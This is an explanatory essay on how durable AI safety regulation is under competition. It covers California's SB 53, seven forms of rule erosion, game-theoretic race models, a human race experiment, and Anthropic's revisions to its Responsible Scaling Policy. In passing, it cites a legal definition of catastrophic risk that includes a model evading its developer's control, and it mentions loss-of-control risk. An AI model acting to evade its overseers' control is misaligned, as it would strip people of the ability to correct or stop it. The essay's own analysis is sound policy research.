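# How durable AI safety regulation is under economic and military competition

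## What does it mean for an AI safety rule to last?

AI safety rules are limits and duties that companies and governments adopt to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. They include laws, presidential orders, agreements between states, and promises companies make about their own products. The rules for the most capable systems are mostly a few years old. The leading AI firms watch one another closely, and the countries they operate in treat AI as important to their economic and military standing. Whether the rules can survive the fear of falling behind depends partly on what "survive" means.

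### The systems and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It learns from huge quantities of text, images and other data, and can then write software, answer scientific questions or work through a long computer task with little supervision. The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR's test could measure. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

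Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California chose a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based body and its invited experts, instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number. A developer can estimate operations before training starts, which is hard to do with capabilities, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust as the technology changes.

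SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

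Evidence for these dangers is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Using evidence from before December 2025, the review judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control, in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

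Other researchers use a much higher threshold for catastrophe than California does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets it at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, and calls a disaster "existential" if humanity could never recover from it. A rule might therefore prevent every incident that California had in mind and still do nothing about the disasters that worry Grey and Segerie most.

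Competition is itself one of the hazards studied in this literature. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Grey and Segerie argue that racing makes misuse and accidents more likely, so the probability of harm from racing overlaps with the probability of harm from those two risks. In the worst case, competition leads to a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their standards because the others do or might.

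Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than today's. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a more powerful system, which is more skilled than the most capable humans, can work alone for weeks, and can run in millions of copies. Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ partly because forecasters have different systems in mind. The date matters because it is easier for a rule to last three years than thirty.

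### Which rules are hardest to undo?

Company policy is the easiest kind of rule to undo, because the company that wrote it can change it. A frontier safety policy is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

In a voluntary accord, several companies make the same promise, sometimes to a government. A company that walks away risks its reputation and gives the others an excuse to follow. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a loose version. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Each would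 commit individually, so a laboratory that changed its mind would break only its own promise.

An executive order has the force of government behind it, but a later president can revoke it with a signature. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order soon after taking office in 2025. A statute is harder to remove, since the legislature must vote again and the executive must usually agree. A treaty can be harder still to abandon, because the other parties will see a state leave, often after a notice period, and may respond in kind. A state can also stay in a treaty and cheat, so treaties depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its commitment.

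This ranking measures how hard it is to formally exit a rule, but a rule near the top can still let companies change much of what it requires of them. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its content. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The commitments in a framework are therefore still close to company policy, even though the law requires developers to have one.

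### Durability and seven forms of erosion

Durability is how long a rule stays in force and keeps constraining behaviour once someone has a strong reason to drop it. That last condition matters most, because a promise not to release a dangerous model is easy to keep until the company has such a model and a rival is about to release its own.

Rules can lose their force in seven ways, and only one of them removes the text:

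- Repeal ends a rule outright. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons systems, as Abiri notes.
- Delay keeps the text and moves the date, as when the European Union postponed duties under its AI Act.
- Dilution keeps the rule and lowers what it requires. Anthropic still has a frontier safety policy, but without its earlier commitment to pause.
- Exemption takes some people or activities out of a rule's reach. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so the law covers less of the danger if more of the work moves into federal hands.
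- Override happens when a higher authority displaces a lower one's rule. SB 53 itself displaces local rules on frontier developers that date from after 1 January 2025, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. Where federal law displaces state law, Americans speak of preemption.
- Non-enforcement leaves a rule standing that nobody applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, warned that enforcement of the California law would depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
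- Obsolescence leaves the rule as it was while the technology moves out from under it.

Obsolescence is the easiest to overlook because a rule can become obsolete without anyone deciding to change it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported his conclusion that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for the same work. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower, though it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most rivals'. A commenter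 replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that McCandlish's statement about "most" models is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the 10^26 threshold.

California's legislators foresaw the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. But the department can only recommend a change, and the legislature would then have to act on it despite any lobbying the proposal attracts.

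Some weakening happens before a rule is enacted. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He later signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Because SB 1047 never became law, a count of repeals and delays that begins at enactment would leave it out. Such a count will make rules look more durable than they are, because the provisions with the most powerful opponents may already have been removed.

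### A lasting rule may do nothing

Durability is separate from effectiveness, which is whether a rule reduces harm. SB 53 could remain in force for decades and do little to reduce harm if its threshold excludes the dangerous models, or if companies write frameworks that commit them to nothing difficult.

A rule can also disappear after it has changed what people do. Companies began publishing frontier safety policies voluntarily, and by 2025 the practice was common enough that California's legislature called it an industry best practice in the preamble to SB 53. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. If every company now withdrew its original pledge, California would still require a framework from the largest developers, with civil penalties for ignoring it. Judging those pledges only by how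 long they lasted would therefore miss most of their effect.

### Did competition do it?

When a government loosens a rule during a technological race, competition is an obvious possible reason, but there are others. The rule may have been badly designed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof leave people exposed in the meantime. A legislature that repeals an ineffective early rule has corrected a mistake. A rule may also be loosened because a different party has taken office. Trump called the requirements of Biden's order "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, but a new president from the opposing party might well have revoked it even without competition from China.

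Companies can also cite competition to oppose rules they have other reasons to dislike. Abiri points to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who warned in notes prepared for Senate testimony in 2018 that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. In 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state AI rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Both companies would have fewer rules to follow without those laws, whatever China did. Abiri, who advocates stronger rules, concludes that the case for sacrificing regulation persists because it serves powerful interests, though a self-serving argument can still be correct.

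Four questions help to separate the causes when a safety rule is loosened: what did the decision loosen, who asked for it, what reason did they give, and what survived? Competitive pressure should most weaken requirements that slow a company down or cost it money relative to rivals, such as testing before release, and leave inexpensive paperwork alone. Lobbying records help show who asked for a change, but they go out of date quickly. For example, a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the trade group TechNet as opposing SB 53 unless amended, but notes that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after late changes to the bill.

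Before finalizing China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators dropped a blanket requirement for advance licensing and a clause on the truth and accuracy of output. They kept algorithm filings, security assessments and strict content controls. Who asked for the changes is unknown. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and that scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive revisions. Reuters took the changes as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Dropping blanket licensing fits well with competitive pressure. The removal of the accuracy clause is weaker evidence of that pressure, since Abiri calls the clause unrealistic and regulators might have cut it anyway. The content controls must burden Chinese developers, so Beijing was evidently willing to accept that burden for the rules it cared about most.

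### The main positions

Some people expect safety rules to collapse under competition, because following them puts a company or country at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Others think rules are more durable than they appear, because undoing one takes effort and because staff, customers and courts come to rely on it. A third group accepts that rules may last but thinks they only delay the harm. Critics of regulation object to durability itself, because they argue that a lasting rule can hold back useful technology or make an early mistake hard to correct. The record of repeals, delays and exemptions is mainly evidence about whether rules last, and it can't establish whether a surviving rule was worth having.

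## Why would competition weaken safety rules, and when would it not?

The case for expecting safety rules to collapse rests on incentives. Expert ratings like those Saeri and colleagues collected show concern about racing, but they don't explain how it causes harm or what would stop it. Economists and game theorists have built formal models to explain this, and the models' conclusions vary a good deal with their assumptions.

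### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

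A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays when

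s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (s = Δ/e), or to full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% risk. The leader accepts this risk even though every team judges the danger correctly, because it would lose if it took more care.

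A safety rule in this model is a minimum value of s, and its effect depends on who has to obey it. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and only the leader is required to keep s at 0.9. The second team now wins with safety just under 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%, but the leader loses everything it cared about, so it has a strong reason to drop the rule. If the rule binds both teams, the second team can't cut its safety far enough to overtake, and the leader can stay ahead even at full safety.

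More information makes this race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities, because they can then see when the race is close. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, respectively.

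Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If skill matters enough compared with corner-cutting, extra teams make such a win less likely. At enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

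### More firms, and a prize for arriving first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI, if reached, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

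The critical number also matters for proposals to restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also reduce the danger, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how strongly competition pushes laboratories to hurry. In its model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that hurries gets its payoff sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy the other two laboratories' stakes.

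In the main scenario, the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a rule required them all to spend the same share, set to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Gan then asks how much of that gap comes from the prize. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after making each laboratory count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%, and the danger laboratories don't count matters more than the prize.

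These percentages are much less certain than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then adjusted the pull of the prize until they did, so the prize's importance partly follows from that assumption. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no pull is strong enough to produce the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, below that threshold, although their questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

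The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan mostly agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how the number of competitors affects risk. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four, assuming that extra laboratories share a fixed total of danger. If each laboratory adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

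### When rivals hold back without a government

A race can also give firms a reason to restrain themselves, if a disaster would ruin them too and they can watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

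The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which reflects what a firm gains when both firms advance. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which reflects what a firm gains by advancing alone.

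The firms race when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that the firms advance only as fast as safety does. Between the cutoffs, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that both prefer pacing may still race, because neither gains by slowing down if its rival won't. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

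Below the lower cutoff, firms would rather race than slow down. They count only their own lost profits, so the danger to everyone else could still be unacceptable. The whole industry would then oppose a safety rule, and a government couldn't expect any firm to welcome it as protection from its rivals.

Pacing gets harder when firms can hide what they have built. If a new model stays secret until its release, pacing at intermediate risk survives only when the delay before release is short enough. Otherwise a firm can speed up, build a lead and keep it after the rival finds out. At high risk, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm is no better off speeding up even if nobody notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

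That advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that information is dangerous. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about timing. In their 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so learning that the race is close can only tempt it to cut corners. If firms can keep adjusting, they can respond to a rival's move, and the prospect of a response deters the rival from making it.

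Even then, transparency can do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop developing but can't restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if detection is slow enough, they may race until disaster strikes. When a firm also suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

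### Two games that look alike

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and races only because it fears the other will race. A rule in a prisoner's dilemma lasts only while penalties back it, because every party wants to break it even when all the others obey. In an assurance game, a rule can largely sustain itself if it makes each party confident that the others will obey.

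*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, contains both games. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or spend a period testing it. An unsafe product causes harm, and the firm pays some liability for that harm before withdrawing the product. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

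Some illustrative numbers show how one game turns into the other. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period when it has the market to itself, each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and liability for an unsafe product is 2. Testing catches every fault, and profits in the second period count as much as those in the first. The two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these expected profits for one firm:

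| What the firms do | Early firm keeps 60% of the market | Early firm keeps 80% | Early firm keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| This firm releases early, rival tests | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| This firm tests, rival releases early | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both release early | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If the firm that releases early keeps 95% of the market, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing early has a higher payoff than testing, whether the rival tests (0.38 against 0.36) or not (0.26 against 0.14), so both firms rush and end up worse off than if both had tested. At 80%, they are in an assurance game, in which each firm will test if it expects its rival to test, but rush if it expects its rival to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, there is no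 race.

Higher liability can also end the race. If it rises from 2 to 3 in this example, neither firm gains by releasing early, even if the early firm would keep almost the whole market.

The Toulouse model has two other results that differ from the usual account. A race is more likely when the firms' products are alike, because both are then more likely to be safe and being first is worth more. Competition can also sometimes make firms too slow, because each wants to learn from the other's release before risking its own. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and carry on, so it fits a harmful product launch much better than an irreversible disaster.

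It isn't clear whether the leading AI companies are playing an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit either game, because players in both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A player who was sure that everyone else had stopped, and that nobody could catch it carrying on, would also stop in an assurance game but would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

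*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". It has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. It is sensible to vary that number because, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, much depends on the size of the danger. It also matters how much a leader would gain by cheating and how long it could hide the cheating.

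### An experiment with people

Game theory assumes that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round.

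The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, added later, the figure was 64%.

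The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe roughly doubled after the opponent played Unsafe. Participants were also more likely to switch to Safe when the opponent had just played Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each participant did in the first round. For participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han call all these analyses exploratory because they turned to them after their original predictions had failed. They also warn against treating the imitation result as proof that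 one player's move caused the other's.

The experiment has larger limits as evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, which gave people a reason to play Unsafe even without the race. The risk fell only on the winner, never on bystanders. Participants played online for a few pounds and had no customers, lawyers, regulators or worried employees to consider. The study gives some support to the idea that people match an opponent's risk-taking, but it can't be used to estimate how much a company would relax its safety policy because a competitor had moved ahead.

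### What takes the pressure off

A danger that also threatens the winner is not enough to stop a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner loses everything in a disaster, but teams with high enmity still take the risk because they think losing the race is just as bad. The shared danger restrains a competitor that finds defeat tolerable compared with disaster. A company that expects to survive in second place has more reason to be careful than one that expects to go out of business if it loses.

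Customers who pay for reliability would also help. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs, and safety earns a team nothing extra in the 2013 race, but the race model is easy to extend. Suppose customers' preference for safer products offsets half of the score a team loses by being safe. The score becomes c − s/2, and the leader's safety rises from Δ/e to 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If the preference offsets three quarters of the lost score, the risk falls to 20%.

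That protection is uneven, because customers mostly pay for what affects them. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer errors or doesn't leak its data, but it has little commercial reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a pathogen. Market demand should therefore help preserve rules about reliability and do much less for rules about catastrophic misuse, even though the second kind may matter more.

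A large lead also lets a company be careful, but only while the lead lasts. If safety work uses up the lead, or a rival catches up for some other reason, following the same safety rule could put the company behind. So a company's conduct when it was far ahead is poor evidence of what it will do in a close race.

Rules that bind everyone work best in these models. Gan compares a common limit on research with the same limit adopted by a single laboratory. When one laboratory restrains itself, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

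A rule that applies to every laboratory can still fall short of its aim if it doesn't limit the speed of development. If all laboratories had to raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5% to 25%, they would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

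In Gan's model, each laboratory would still gain by speeding up alone, even under a rule that limits speed for everyone. A company in that position can support the rule in public while it asks for an exemption, lobbies for weak enforcement or does the restricted work in secret. Competition would then leave the rule diluted and unenforced, though it might never be repealed.

### Can one company start a race to the top?

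Anthropic has long argued that competition can also raise standards, and it hopes for a "race to the top". If a frontier company adopts a strong safety practice and still succeeds, customers, employees and regulators can ask its rivals why they haven't done the same.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors told UChicago Harris that in their theoretical model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. The model also suggests that a new government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more careful.

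A safety-minded AI company's commitment to let rivals overtake it has to be credible. A private company that must raise money and keep its customers will find it harder to convince them. If rivals don't believe the commitment, the company has only added another competitor to the race, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that pushes everyone towards speed. So the case for founding such a company depends on how differently it behaves from existing firms.

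Gan is less encouraging about how rivals respond. When laboratories are nearly level and one slows slightly, the others also slow down only if the commercial prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is small, they speed up. In the main scenario, the two effects cancel out, and the others don't respond when one laboratory slows slightly.

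A common objection to the race to the top is that AI companies copy one another's safety practices too slowly. How much this matters depends on whether customers value the practice. If they do, slow copying helps the pioneer, because it can sell something its rivals lack. If the practice only adds delay and expense, the pioneer bears both alone until the others follow, and has a reason to drop the practice before they do.

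Frontier safety policies spread to three companies in eight months. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But publishing a policy demands less of a company than delaying a model, and it doesn't show whether the company will keep to the policy under pressure. In an 18-month takeoff like the one in Gan's scenario, a more demanding practice that spread at the same pace would reach the third company when the period was almost half over.

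## Have AI companies kept their own safety commitments when rivals pressed?

Anthropic published a frontier safety policy before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, and has revised it eight times since. The revisions show in detail which promises the company kept and which it dropped as its models grew more capable. OpenAI's record consists more of actions. In 2026, while competing with Anthropic for the lead, it paused training, delayed one model and abandoned another.

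### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 safeguards, for example, are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

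After three revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels.

The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that Anthropic loosened some details of its commitments. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also replaced a fixed sixfold margin between its current models and the danger threshold with a looser duty to estimate how fast capabilities would grow. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic gave technical reasons, for example that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It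 also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On their own, these revisions are weak evidence of competitive pressure.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time and narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The only insiders previously left off that list were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version left off all sophisticated insiders and all insiders a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a would-be weapon-maker was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but when a company lowers a requirement just as it starts to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or was about to fail the original requirement.

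Even so, the 2023 policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed this alone and at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies had since adopted similar filters for biological weapons.

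### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic's general promise to pause ended on 24 February 2026, 29 months after the company made it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The two lists differ most for the most powerful systems. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer make a strong case that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Its own commitments are to do ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish its findings. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

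At the lower end, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It had already built them, so it knew it could keep this promise.

The new version also added three kinds of disclosure:

- Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks their benefits justify the danger.
- It must publish a safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will grade itself in public. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them: it had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention.
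- Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. None of its models met that description in February.

Another clause covers cases where Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The company can still do so, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive.

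Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible".

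The policy also argues from competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company gave up the promise because it expected to face this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

### The case that Appendix A leaves out

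An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model because of what its competitors are doing. It covers three situations. The last row of this table shows a fourth, for which the appendix contains no specific commitment.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
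| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

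The first commitment resembles what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' race, and the second resembles what a player does in an assurance game. Neither applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a safety rule. Even in the cases they cover, applying them depends on evidence about other companies' private work, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough.

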